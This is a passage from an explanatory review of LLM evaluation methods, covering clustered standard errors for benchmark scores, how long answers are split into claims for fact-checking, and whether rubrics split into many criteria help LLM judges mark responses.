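independent ones. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, attributes the divisor to the statistician Leslie Kish, who called it the design effect. The table applies the formula to Kimi K3's score of 89.2% on SciCode's steps. The correlations are invented, because the published totals don't show the true value.

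| Correlation within a problem | Equivalent number of independent steps | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 287 | ±3.6 points |
| 0.3 | 140 | ±5.1 points |
| 1 | 64 | ±7.6 points |

The formula works best when the groups are similar in size. SciCode's problems have very different lengths, which would probably widen the margins further.

A tester with the full results doesn't have to guess the correlation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors. In a simplified version of the method, the tester subtracts the average score from each result, adds up the differences within each group of related results, squares the group totals and adds them together. The tester then takes the square root of that sum and divides it by the number of results to get the standard error.

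Suppose a model attempts four problems with three steps each, passing every step of three problems and none of the fourth. Its average is 0.75. The group totals are 0.75 for each solved problem and −2.25 for the failed one, so the standard error is

√(0.75² + 0.75² + 0.75² + 2.25²) / 12 = 0.22.

Treating the 12 steps as independent would give a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 12), or about 0.13. The larger figure matches the standard error for four independent results because the steps within each problem all had the same result.

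Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. It was 1.88 times on MGSM, which translates each mathematics question into several languages, and only 1.10 times on the reading test RACE-H. The size of the correction therefore depends heavily on the benchmark. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found groups of similar questions in every benchmark it examined, including those whose designers had not grouped questions deliberately.

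DiagnosticIQ's questions are more heavily clustered than SciCode's. De Silva and colleagues generated 5,180 of them from 118 maintenance rules, about 44 questions per rule. Treating each rule as the unit made the error bars 3.2 times as wide. Claude Opus 4.6's lead over the next model had a p-value of 0.15 when they counted questions and 0.51 when they counted rules. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the models were equally good.) Neither p-value shows a real difference, but counting questions makes the evidence for one look stronger than it is.

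De Silva and colleagues also estimate that the 5,180 questions provide only as much information as about 130 independent questions. That estimate seems too low, since error bars 3.2 times as wide correspond to about 500 independent questions (5,180 / 3.2²), but either figure implies that most of the questions add little information.

Clustered standard errors become unreliable when there are few groups. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum, so SciCode's 64 problems are barely enough. A tester can also estimate the error by repeatedly drawing random samples of the results, as long as each sample takes whole problems. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this.

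These corrections also apply to the fraction passed and to weighted scores. A rubric designer can give correlated criteria less weight, but that changes the score, while clustered standard errors change only its margin of error.

Splitting the same problems into more steps narrows that margin only a little. With a correlation of 0.3, SciCode's 287 steps give about as much information as 140 independent ones. Dividing every step in two would raise this to about 169 if the correlation stayed the same, compared with about 281 from doubling the number of problems.

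## How finely should a long answer be cut into claims?

A claim should be small enough for the checker (the person or model that verifies it) to give a clear verdict, but include enough context to show what it is about. The best size depends on the checker. In recent tests, very coarse and very fine splits both made checking less accurate, and some checkers did just as well on whole sentences.

### Split, then check

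In FActScore, which Min and colleagues used on biographies, a language model first rewrites a long answer as a list of atomic claims. A checker then decides whether a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, supports each claim. The answer's score is the fraction of its claims that the source supports. A model's overall score is the average over its answers, leaving out refusals.

The method gives every claim equal weight. It also assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they nearly meet both conditions. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same steps and assumptions.

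In the original study, a model drafted the claims and paid annotators corrected them. Other annotators then checked the claims against Wikipedia. The biographies averaged 110 to 155 words and 26 to 41 claims, depending on the model that wrote them. Checking one biography cost about $4. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%.

Min and colleagues also automated the checking. ChatGPT judged single claims more accurately than a small Llama model, but most of its mistakes were to accept unsupported claims, so its estimate of InstructGPT's score, 47.6%, was about five points too high. The Llama model, combined with a second test, made mistakes in both directions that largely cancelled out, giving an estimate of 41.1%. A checker can therefore get the overall score nearly right even if many of its verdicts are wrong.

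The score ignores omissions, so it was high for a biography of Mary I of England that explained how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. Some judges split the reference answer instead of the response, so omissions lose marks. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims and the share of refusals alongside the score. In their tests, GPT-4 made about 61 claims per biography and the Alpaca models about 17.

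### How the split changes the score

Suppose an answer contains four claims and one is false, so it scores 75%. If the splitter cuts each true claim into three and leaves the false one whole, nine of the ten claims are true and the same answer scores 90%.

Cutting every claim into three doesn't necessarily restore the original score. Suppose three of an answer's four claims are true, and the false one, "She moved to Rome in 1962 to teach", is wrong only about the year. It splits into one false claim and two true ones, so 11 of the 12 claims are true and the score rises from 75% to 92%. A splitter can also lower the score by repeating the wrong year in several claims.

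*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) measured these effects by splitting the same 6,000 biographies, 500 from each of twelve models, in several ways. The last column of the table shows how many of the claims followed from their source sentence.

| Splitting method | Claims per biography | FActScore | Claims faithful to the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, an earlier dataset | 20.2 | 33.0% | 98.1% |
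| Prompt with a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 33.8% | 93.9% |
| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% | 97.2% |
| Prompt to split "as much as possible" | 32.9 | 34.9% | 97.2% |
| Grammar software, with a model tidying the wording | 33.2 | 24.1% | 86.0% |
| Prompt with the researchers' own examples | 43.5 | 33.0% | 96.0% |

The finest split produced more than twice as many claims as the coarsest, but both gave an average score of 33.0%. The average scores from the five prompts differed by only 2.3 points. The grammar software was the outlier, and it produced claims such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights.

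Scores for individual models vary more than the averages do. GPT-4 scored between 51.1% and 56.1%, depending on the prompt. It scored higher than ChatGPT under all five prompts, but lower with the grammar software. Scores from different splitting methods are therefore hard to compare, even when the methods mostly agree on which model is best.

### What makes a good split

Wanner and colleagues want a split to be faithful, complete and atomic. In their example, the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic" should be split into four claims: that Babbage was French, a mathematician, a philosopher and a food critic. Adding that he was a dancer would make the split unfaithful, and leaving out the food critic would make it incomplete. "Babbage was a French mathematician" is not atomic because it combines two claims. A checker would have to reject it because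 Babbage was English, so the answer would get no credit for correctly calling him a mathematician.

Faithfulness here means that a claim matches the sentence it came from, even if that sentence is wrong. If a splitter corrects "French" to "English", it hides the error that the checker is meant to find.

The researchers based a stricter definition of "atomic" on the work of the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Under this definition, an atomic claim states either a property of one thing or a relation between two things. They split 21 example sentences this way by hand and put them in the prompt. The examples seemed to matter more than the instructions, since two prompts with the same examples but different instructions gave similar splits.

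Even so, none of the methods reached the smallest possible claims. For example, one sentence gave the date and place of Alfred Hitchcock's death, but no method produced the claim that he had died, and none split the date into day, month and year. Splitting the date would rarely help a checker, though.

To compare splitting methods, Wanner and colleagues counted the faithful claims each one produced per biography. Their own method produced the most, at 42.3, and the WiCE prompt the fewest, at 20.0. But Huang (2025) points out in *DecMetrics* that a splitter could get a very high count by paraphrasing the same claim over and over.

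Huang scores a split on three measures instead:

- **Completeness** is the probability, estimated by a model, that the claims taken together support the original text.
- **Correctness** is the share of claims that the original text supports.
- **Semantic entropy** measures how varied the claims are. A model groups claims that overlap in meaning, and the measure is −(P₁ ln P₁ + P₂ ln P₂ + …), where each P is the share of claims in one group.

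Completeness is close to sufficiency, because it measures whether the parts guarantee the whole. The four separate claims about Babbage have an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. If three of them were paraphrases of one another, the entropy would be 0.56. A splitter needs to do well on all three measures. The original sentence, returned unsplit, would score highly on completeness and correctness but have an entropy of zero. A list of unrelated claims would have high entropy but fail the other two measures.

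Entropy still favours fine splits, because eight distinct claims score 2.08 even if fewer would have been enough. None of the three measures directly tests whether a claim makes sense by itself. The models that calculate these measures were 99% accurate on a fairly easy test, with examples built the same way as their training data, but 72% and 83% accurate on two general datasets about whether one sentence supports another.

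### Claims that lose their context

A claim that stands alone can be true of the wrong person, as in the paragraph about Dick Hanley. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of an answer about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, that says she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" is not enough, because a checker might find a page about someone else with that name.

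Adding every known detail causes a different problem. If the claim also gives Jansson's birth date and club, a page that confirms the medal but omits the birth date doesn't support the whole claim. Gunjal and Durrett therefore propose "molecular facts", which contain just enough context to identify their subject. The splitter should choose a description that many sources would confirm, such as "the Swedish footballer".

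The method uses two calls to GPT-4 Turbo. The first identifies the claim's subject and checks whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the model selects a type of detail that would resolve the ambiguity, such as profession or birth year. The second call rewrites the claim to include that detail.

They tested it on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name, such as the two Dick Hanleys. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human verdict and was based on the right person's page.

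| Form of the claim | All claims | Unsupported claims only |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic, no added context | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Molecular | 74.7% | 38.8% |
| Simple instruction to add context | 76.2% | 33.6% |

Context clearly helped, but the molecular method was not the most accurate overall. Judging by the percentages, it got only six more of the 116 unsupported claims right than the simple instruction did, and every method got most of them wrong. Its main advantage was conciseness. In a sample of 25 claims, Gunjal and Durrett judged 52% of the molecular versions to be clear without unnecessary detail, compared with 16% of those from the simple instruction.

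Splitting removes context and rewriting puts it back, so the two steps can work against each other. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) illustrates this with a biography that calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. The sentence splits into three claims: he was a director, he worked in 1930s cinema, and he was highly influential. Only the second is false. If the splitter adds context to all three, each mentions the 1930s and becomes false, so the score falls from two thirds to zero.

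Adding context to each sentence before splitting it doesn't solve this either. The added context, such as the fact that Tarantino is an American filmmaker, may then count as a separate claim for every sentence, which inflates the score.

DnDScore gives the checker both a short version of each claim and a version with added context. The checker uses the context to identify who or what the claim is about, but judges only the short version. In one case, the splitter had added another wrestler's name to the claim that Fuerza Guerrera began his wrestling career. The checker rejected the expanded claim when given it alone, but accepted the short claim when given both.

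Scores depended heavily on the method. The same biographies scored 33.0% with short claims alone, 46.0% with expanded claims, and between 41.5% and 61.5% with variants of DnDScore. In one comparison, giving the checker both the short and expanded claims changed 17% of its verdicts, nearly all from unsupported to supported.

Some of these changes are clearly right, but the researchers compared the verdicts with one another, not with human verdicts, so the higher scores may not be more accurate. The added context comes mostly from the answer under test, and a checker might rely on it too heavily. Repetition mattered much less. Removing duplicate and uninformative claims cut the average number of claims from about 43 to 24 but lowered the score for short claims by less than one point.

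Missing context is less common in ordinary text than in biographies chosen for ambiguous names. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. Thirteen claims, or 3.2%, needed the surrounding text to make sense, and only one misstated the response.

### Does splitting make checking more accurate?

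*MiniCheck* (2024) tested whether a checker needs sentences split into claims when it already has the relevant document. The test used about 13,000 examples from ten datasets. In the split version, a sentence counted as supported only if the document supported every claim in it. The test measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported sentences and the accuracy on unsupported ones, so a checker that accepts everything scores 50%.

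GPT-4 scored 75.3% on whole sentences and 75.6% on split ones. Most sentences contained two to four claims, so splitting required about two to four times as many checks, and the total cost rose from $107 to $212. With splitting, smaller checkers' scores changed by anywhere from -3.3 to +1.2 points. The best of the paper's own small models, which had learned to check several facts at once, lost 1.4 points.

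Splitting can hurt partly because every extra claim is another chance to reject a true sentence by mistake. If a checker accepts 95% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, it accepts only 86% of true sentences that contain three claims (0.95³). Splitting has to catch enough additional false sentences to make up for these mistakes.

Splitting has other uses that the test didn't measure. It shows which part of a sentence is wrong, and it may help a search engine find evidence when nobody has supplied a document.

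### Fitting the claims to the checker

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, looked for the size of claim that suits each checker. They measure size as

atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the claim).

A higher atomicity means a larger claim, despite the name. A claim with one fact has an atomicity of 0, one with two facts has 1, and one with four has 2. Claims at −1 are partly trivial, such as "String exists", which comes from "The String is a collection of poetry".

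The researchers built claims of different sizes by merging or splitting FActScore's atomic claims. They measured each checker's confidence, the gap between the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false". With retrieved passages as evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident when a claim contained one fact. An older Llama model was most confident with two facts, and a small model trained on FActScore data was most confident with four.

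They then trained a small program to decide when to split. It starts with a whole claim and chooses whether to leave it alone or have a language model cut it in two. After each cut, the program receives a reward equal to the checker's average confidence in the new claims minus its confidence in the old one. The process continues until the program leaves every remaining claim alone. The splitting model and the checker do not change during training.

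On claims with two or four facts, the program raised confidence by an average of 0.07 over four fixed ways of splitting. It also raised accuracy by 12 percentage points on claims from PerplexityAI's biographies. But on ChatGPT's biographies, accuracy fell for the larger claims. For claims with four facts and retrieved evidence, it was 65%, versus 81% to 89% for the fixed methods. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the program can learn to make a checker more confident without making it more accurate, which they attribute to weak checkers and harder claims.

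Another possible explanation is that the methods differ in how often they lead the checker to reject claims. When the checker had worked examples instead of retrieved evidence, all four fixed methods scored exactly 83.5% on the four-fact claims from ChatGPT, as they would if the checker rejected every claim and 83.5% of the claims were false. In that case, a method that leads the checker to reject fewer claims would score lower on ChatGPT's mostly false claims and higher on PerplexityAI's, which seem to be mostly true.

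In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write better claims and choose their size. For each sentence, the model finds the checkable content, adds any missing context, notes relationships such as cause or negation, and then writes the claims. It first learned from about 13,700 examples written by a much larger model. Further training rewarded it for correct formatting, for claims that led the checker to the right verdict, and for claims that a judge found clear, relevant and faithful.

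The table shows average results over six sets of claims and responses, using balanced accuracy.

| Splitting method | Claims per text | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues' program | 1.7 | 64.7% |
| Magomere and colleagues' prompt, no training | 7.8 | 68.5% |
| Magomere and colleagues' trained model | 8.1 | 71.4% |
| VeriScore, a prompt for checkable claims only | 8.3 | 69.6% |
| FActScore's prompt | 22.9 | 64.3% |

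Medium-sized claims did best, but the methods differed in more than claim size. Lu and colleagues' program used a different splitting model and checker. FActScore's prompt, given to a small Llama model, produced about 11 claims from one sentence, compared with 4.4 in the original study of ChatGPT's biographies. Human markers found that the claims nearly always overlapped and that some were trivial, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". The prompt's low score may therefore be due more to repetition than to the small size of its claims.

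Leaving claims whole caused a more serious failure on long responses from Microsoft Copilot. With Lu and colleagues' program, the checker accepted 94% of the supported responses but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones. Unsupported responses usually mix true and false statements. If the claim "the company opened in Lyon in 1990 and went bankrupt in 2003" is left whole, a search may find only pages about the opening, and the checker may overlook the false bankruptcy. The F1 score did not reveal this failure, because the program still scored higher than any other method on the Copilot responses.

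Magomere and colleagues' model caught 50% of the unsupported responses and accepted only 61% of the supported ones. Its balanced accuracy on this set was 55.5%, and no method reached 57%. Splitting therefore worked much less well on long answers than on single sentences from biographies, where the trained model scored about 80%.

Training on the checker's verdict alone made the claims too coarse. The number of claims per sentence fell from 2.0 to 1.5 on PerplexityAI's biographies, and the F1 score on a different dataset fell from 68.6% to 64.9%. Adding the other training and rewards raised the F1 score to 67.2%, still slightly below the untrained model's. With a checker it had not been trained for, the fully trained model beat the untrained one on four of the six sets.

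Sentences within one answer can also differ in how finely they need to be divided. *ElementCheck* (August 2026) proposes checking each sentence at a level of detail that suits its complexity. It also matches human verdicts on claims to the sentences they came from, producing a dataset of 5,020 checked sentences from 380 responses. *TriQua* (August 2026) is another attempt to keep claims small without losing the context they need.

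## Do many small criteria mark better than one overall judgement?

Marking with many small criteria can work better than making one overall judgement if the criteria pick out differences that matter between real responses. Criteria that a model writes from the question alone often make a judge less accurate. Experiments published in 2026 had conflicting results on whether splitting a rubric helps, mainly because they differed in what judges had to produce and in what the split rubric was compared with.

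### Splitting criteria until they tell responses apart

The strongest results in favour of splitting come from Meta. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, describe a method called Recursive Rubric Decomposition, which writes a new rubric for each question:

1. A language model reads the question and eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes criteria.
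2. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
3. One filter discards any criterion that favours a weak model's output (Llama 3 8B) over GPT-4o's, because it probably rewards the wrong thing. Another discards criteria that largely repeat existing ones.
4. The cycle continues until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

Suppose someone asks what to do about a knee that hurts after running. If all eight responses met the criterion "gives safe advice", the model would split it, perhaps into "advises a break from running" and "says when to see a doctor". If only two responses said when to see a doctor, that criterion would stay whole. The average number of criteria per question grew from 7.4 to about 20 by the third round and then levelled off. Simple questions ended with fewer criteria than complex ones.

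Shen and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of responses. The judge had to choose the better response in each pair, so guessing would be right half the time. They used 350 pairs of GPT-4o responses from JudgeBench, which covers hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. A second test, PPE, had about 10,200 pairs with human preferences. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

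| Method | JudgeBench, GPT-4o as judge | JudgeBench, Llama 3.1 405B | PPE, GPT-4o | PPE, Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 57.4 | 67.1 | 66.9 |
| Criteria from the question alone | 42.9 | 41.5 | 55.2 | 56.7 |
| Criteria from the question and sample responses | 66.8 | 56.0 | 64.7 | 65.9 |
| Recursive splitting, equal weights | 70.0 | 61.1 | 71.2 | 68.2 |
| Recursive splitting, weights chosen by a model | 72.4 | 63.5 | 72.6 | 69.7 |
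| Recursive splitting, correlation-aware weights | 73.3 | 64.8 | 73.7 | 70.9 |

Criteria written from the question alone made GPT-4o less accurate than a coin toss on JudgeBench. Shen and colleagues think generic criteria add noise or distract the judge. But noise alone would only pull accuracy towards 50%, so some of these criteria may have favoured the worse response, or ties may have counted as errors.

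Most of GPT-4o's improvement over those criteria on JudgeBench came from showing the model sample responses, which added 23.9 points. Recursive splitting added another 3.2 points and the correlation-aware weights 3.3. In the other three columns, criteria written with sample responses still scored slightly worse than no rubric, and they scored better only after recursive splitting was added.

The full method scored 62.3% on JudgeBench when GPT-4o wrote all eight samples and 72.4% when Gemini wrote them all. Many JudgeBench questions have a correct answer, and Gemini's responses may have revealed it to the criteria writer. If so, part of the gain came from a stronger model's knowledge rather than from finer criteria.

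When Shen and colleagues let splitting run longer by raising the limit from 15 rejected proposals to 20, accuracy with equal weights fell from 70.0% to 66.3%, a difference of 13 pairs. They warn that splitting too far can produce criteria that fit quirks of the eight samples, such as their style. They also recommend switching off or replacing the first filter on topics where people may prefer a weaker model's caution or brevity.

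### Why overlapping criteria add little

Shen and colleagues justify the method with an upper limit on the judge's chance of choosing the wrong response. In its simplest form, each of m criteria votes for one of the two responses, and all votes have equal weight. A vote counts as +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. If the average vote is μ, the variance of the votes is σ² and the correlation between the errors of any two criteria is ρ, the chance of a wrong choice is at most

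e^(−mμ² / (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ])).

For criteria that are each right 80% of the time, μ is 0.6 and σ² is 0.64, which gives these limits.

| Criteria | Limit if errors are unrelated | Limit if errors have a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14% | 50% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 43% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 40% |

The actual error can be much lower than the limit. For example, a majority vote of seven unrelated criteria would be wrong only about 3% of the time. The table shows why the method filters out overlapping criteria. Adding unrelated criteria keeps lowering the limit, but with a correlation of 0.3 it never falls below 39%. The term in square brackets is the design effect that survey statisticians use for grouped results. A criterion that is wrong more often than right has a negative average vote and raises the limit, so the method filters out such criteria too.

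The best weights depend on how often each criterion is right, and a designer can't know that without human verdicts. Correlations between criteria are easier to estimate because they require only a set of responses and their marks on each criterion. Shen and colleagues use these correlations to convert the marks into uncorrelated scores, a step called whitening, and then give those scores equal weight.

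Suppose a rubric has three criteria, two of which are correlated at 0.8 while the third is uncorrelated with either. With equal weights, the correlated pair determines 67% of the score. Whitening gives the three criteria relative weights of about 0.75, 0.75 and 1, which lowers the pair's share to 60%. Even if the pair were nearly identical, its share would be about 59%. Whitening therefore reduces double counting but doesn't remove it, so the method still needs a filter for near-duplicates.

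### RAND's case for a single rubric

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares five ways of getting a model to score a response.

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Single rubric | The judge reads the experts' rubric and gives a score in one call |
| Metaprompting | A model first rewrites the rubric, adding a persona, decision rules and examples |
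| List of items | The judge marks each item on the experts' list in a separate call, and a program adds the marks |
| Criteria decomposition | A model (o4-mini) divides the rubric into criteria and sub-criteria, and a program chooses their weights |
| Prompt optimisation | A program called DSPy searches for wording that reduces the judge's error |

The last two methods tuned the judge on model-written responses to reduce the need for expert marking. The researchers compared each method's scores with experts' scores on four benchmarks: 235 school essays (PERSUADE), 596 responses to harmful requests (HarmBench), 48 answers to biology questions (BioTAQ), and 70 attempts by agents to order DNA from a supplier (TwistDNA).

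The single rubric did best overall. Dev and colleagues report that it reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline judges. But those judges were weaker models that also used a single rubric, so the range reflects the difference between models more than any effect of splitting.

They tried splitting the judgement into criteria only on the essays and the harmful requests, so the direct evidence on splitting comes from those two benchmarks. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the marking scale.

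| Judge | Essays, single rubric | Essays, split | Harmful requests, single rubric | Harmful requests, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 9.8 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 | 14.2 | 11.4 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 15.5 | 10.5 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 | 16.7 | 14.6 | 25.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 | 18.0 | 13.3 | 38.7 |

The split rubric had a larger error in all ten comparisons, although GPT-4.1's two results on essays were almost equal. The error increased most on harmful requests. The experts had judged whether the model complied, and a refusal should score zero whatever its other qualities. A weighted average of nine sub-criteria can easily give a refusal some credit.

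Dev and colleagues suspect that the weights fitted the model-written responses too closely. With two criteria of three sub-criteria each, GPT-4.1 mini had an error of 9.0% on model-written essays and 14.2% on real ones. On the model-written essays, using more sub-criteria did not consistently raise or lower the error. With GPT-4.1 mini judging and o4-mini doing the splitting, the error was 9.3% with four sub-criteria and 8.6% with 16. With 12, it was 8.8% in four groups of three but 10.7% in three groups of four.

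These results are a good reason to be wary of one kind of automatic splitting, but they don't cover others. On real responses, Dev and colleagues tried only one split per benchmark, with six sub-criteria for essays and nine for harmful requests. Four of the five judges came from OpenAI, none was a reasoning model, and all are now old. They also think the benchmarks may be close to the point where mistakes in the experts' marks hide any further improvement.

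### Why the results conflict

Meta compared splitting with a judge that chose between two responses without a rubric, while RAND compared it with a judge that had a rubric written by experts, which for the essays described each of six score levels in detail. A good split can improve on no guidance and still be worse than good guidance. Neither team compared recursive splitting with an expert rubric that the judge applies in one call.

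The criteria were also based on different information. When o4-mini split RAND's rubrics, it had the rubric and some sample questions but no sample responses. This is closer to the condition where GPT-4o scored 42.9% than to the one where it scored 73.3%.

The two tasks are also sensitive to different mistakes. If a set of criteria scores every response 20 points too high, the judge will still choose the better of two responses, but both scores will be wrong. That would be a large error on RAND's measure and no error on Meta's.

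The judge's ability may also matter. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that criteria written from the question alone raised the accuracy of a strong judge, Qwen3.5-397B, from 77.1% to 80.6%, but lowered Llama 3.1 405B's from 57.4% to 41.5%. The Llama figures are identical to Shen and colleagues' on JudgeBench. If Qian and colleagues took them from there, different models probably wrote the two sets of criteria, and that may explain part of the contrast.

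Qian and colleagues' own method, which builds a tree of criteria and tests them on sample responses, raised the Qwen judge's score to 85.7%. A smaller judge, GLM-4.7-Flash, scored 64.3% on JudgeBench with this method and 63.1% with no rubric, a difference of only four pairs. So even carefully made criteria may do little for a judge that can't apply them reliably.

### Splitting the response or the reference answer

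A judge with a reference answer can split that answer, the response, or both. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared these options with an overall judgement. The judge decided whether the reference supported a response fully, partly or not at all, and a response that left something out counted as partly supported.

The table shows accuracy on ASQA, a set of questions that have several answers depending on how the reader interprets them. Each of 200 questions had one complete and one partial response.

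| What the judge splits | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Nothing (overall judgement) | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| The reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| Both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |

One reference covers both the passage and the ratification of the Thirteenth Amendment to the US constitution. Suppose a response gives only the date of ratification. A judge that splits the response gets one claim, finds it in the reference and marks the response as fully supported. The amendment's passage is not on its list, so it misses the omission, and FActScore ignores omissions for the same reason. A judge that splits the reference has both events on its list and can detect that one is missing from the response.

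GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the partial responses when it split the response, but 87% when it split the reference. Telling the model to consider completeness didn't solve the problem. On 50 responses, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78% when told to split the response and consider completeness, compared with 88% to 94% when asked for an overall judgement in different wordings. Splitting the reference used about 28% more tokens than an overall judgement, while splitting both used over 70% more and was less accurate than splitting the reference alone.

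However, the way Zhang constructed the labels favours splitting the reference. The complete responses were exact copies of the reference, and the partial ones contained half of the benchmark's list of answers. A judge that looks for missing parts of the reference therefore repeats almost the same operation that produced the labels.

Zhang also labelled 60 responses by hand, from ASQA and two other datasets, and accepted nine of the partial ASQA responses because they were correct, though incomplete. Under these labels, the order reversed. Claude Opus 4.6 got 54 right by splitting the response, 52 with an overall judgement and 50 by splitting the reference. The differences are tiny, but they show that the best split depends on whether an omission counts as a fault.

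The wrong responses in TruthfulQA are common misconceptions that contradict the reference, not answers that leave things out. On this benchmark, splitting the response was at least as accurate as an overall judgement for every judge. Gemini Flash Lite, for example, scored 96.3% with splitting and 93.0% with an overall judgement. A rubric that lists what a good answer should contain works like a split reference, so it needs extra criteria to catch false additions.

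### General and specific criteria

*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested how specific criteria should be, using HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. Qwen models of several sizes chose the better of two responses under four conditions: with no criteria, with five general ones such as accuracy and completeness, with criteria from a set of 37 that apply across many questions, and with criteria for the particular question.

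In one conversation, someone in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The doctors' criteria for this question give a judge more to look for than "completeness" does. They award ten points for explaining that staff will arrange an urgent transfer and seven for advising the user to raise their hips if the umbilical cord comes out first, and they deduct ten for advice to pull strongly on the baby's head.

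The criteria for the particular question were the most accurate, but those from the set of 37 also did better than no criteria. General criteria produced many ties because the judges often decided that both responses met them. Meta's rule of splitting any criterion that several responses meet deals with the same problem.

Dhole and Agichtein's test probably exaggerates the advantage of specific criteria. Doctors wrote the good responses, while a model wrote the bad ones to meet the criteria for other, randomly chosen questions. Such responses are easy to reject using criteria for the actual question. The judges also made a separate call for each criterion but only one call when they had no criteria, so judging with specific criteria used more computation.

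Specific criteria are expensive to write, and models don't yet write them as well as doctors do. When Qwen3-14B wrote criteria from the question alone, the resulting scores correlated at 0.43 with scores from the doctors' criteria. Showing the model the doctors' criteria for 20 similar questions raised this to 0.55, but also made it write more repetitive criteria, such as one that rewards a response for advising a transfer and another that penalises it for not advising one.

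### Trees, paths and weights

Qian and colleagues studied how the arrangement of criteria affects their quality and the marking. They used 1,500 questions with expert-written criteria, half from HealthBench and half from a benchmark called RubricBench.

The researchers first asked a model to write criteria for each question, either as a flat list or as a tree built from broad headings downwards. The tree covered 57.4% of the experts' criteria and the flat list 52.2% according to one judge, and 43.9% and 42.1% according to a second. Because a tree needs more model calls, the researchers also generated several flat lists per question and averaged their coverage, which was 56.8% with the first judge and 41.1% with the second. The tree still did better, but by less than three points with either judge. Merging the lists, instead of averaging their coverage, might cover as much as a tree.

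Telling the model to write criteria that separate good responses from bad and that different judges mark consistently barely improved the criteria. Selecting criteria by testing them on six sample responses of varied quality worked better, but 17.8% of the criteria chosen this way were invalid for the task. Checking the criteria's meaning first removed the invalid ones. Even then, judges chose the better response only about half the time, so this part of the study doesn't show that the criteria were good enough to use.

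The researchers tested marking by planting faults in correct responses and asking the judge which criteria each response now failed. The judge marked each criterion alone, marked each criterion with the path of headings above it, or started at the top of the tree and marked only the branches that seemed likely to contain a fault. The table gives the percentage of responses for which DeepSeek-V4-Flash found all the failed criteria and no others.

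| Planted faults | Criterion alone | With its path | From the top down |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 26.8% | 30.8% | 26.8% |
| Several in one branch | 11.7% | 12.2% | 10.7% |
| Several in different branches | 23.9% | 28.2% | 16.4% |

The path of headings helps because a short criterion can be ambiguous. "Says whom to contact", for example, means something different under "Emergencies" than under "Paying the bill". When the researchers replaced the headings with unrelated ones, accuracy fell in 11 of 12 comparisons, so the benefit came from the headings' meaning and not just from a longer prompt.

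Marking from the top down saves calls but misses faults. If the judge wrongly passes the "Emergencies" branch, it never marks the criteria inside it, so one mistake can hide several faults. Llama 3.1 405B showed the same pattern, with smaller losses. Marking every leaf, as PaperBench does, takes more calls but avoids missing faults this way.

Finally, Qian and colleagues kept the marks the same and changed only how they combined them. The table shows how often the combined score favoured the better response.

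| Way of combining the marks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Flat list, importance weights from a model | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Tree | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| Flat list, Meta's correlation-aware weights | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| Tree, Meta's correlation-aware weights | 72.5% | 71.3% |

Meta's weights therefore changed accuracy by −1.0 and +0.3 points on the flat list. Shen and colleagues reported gains of 2.5 to 3.7 points over equal weights, but Qian and colleagues started with importance weights chosen by a model. Over that kind of weighting, Shen and colleagues gained only 0.9 to 1.3 points, so the two sets of results are closer than they first appear. On JudgeBench, 0.9 points is three pairs, which could easily be chance. The gains of just over one point on PPE are more convincing because that test has about 10,200 pairs.

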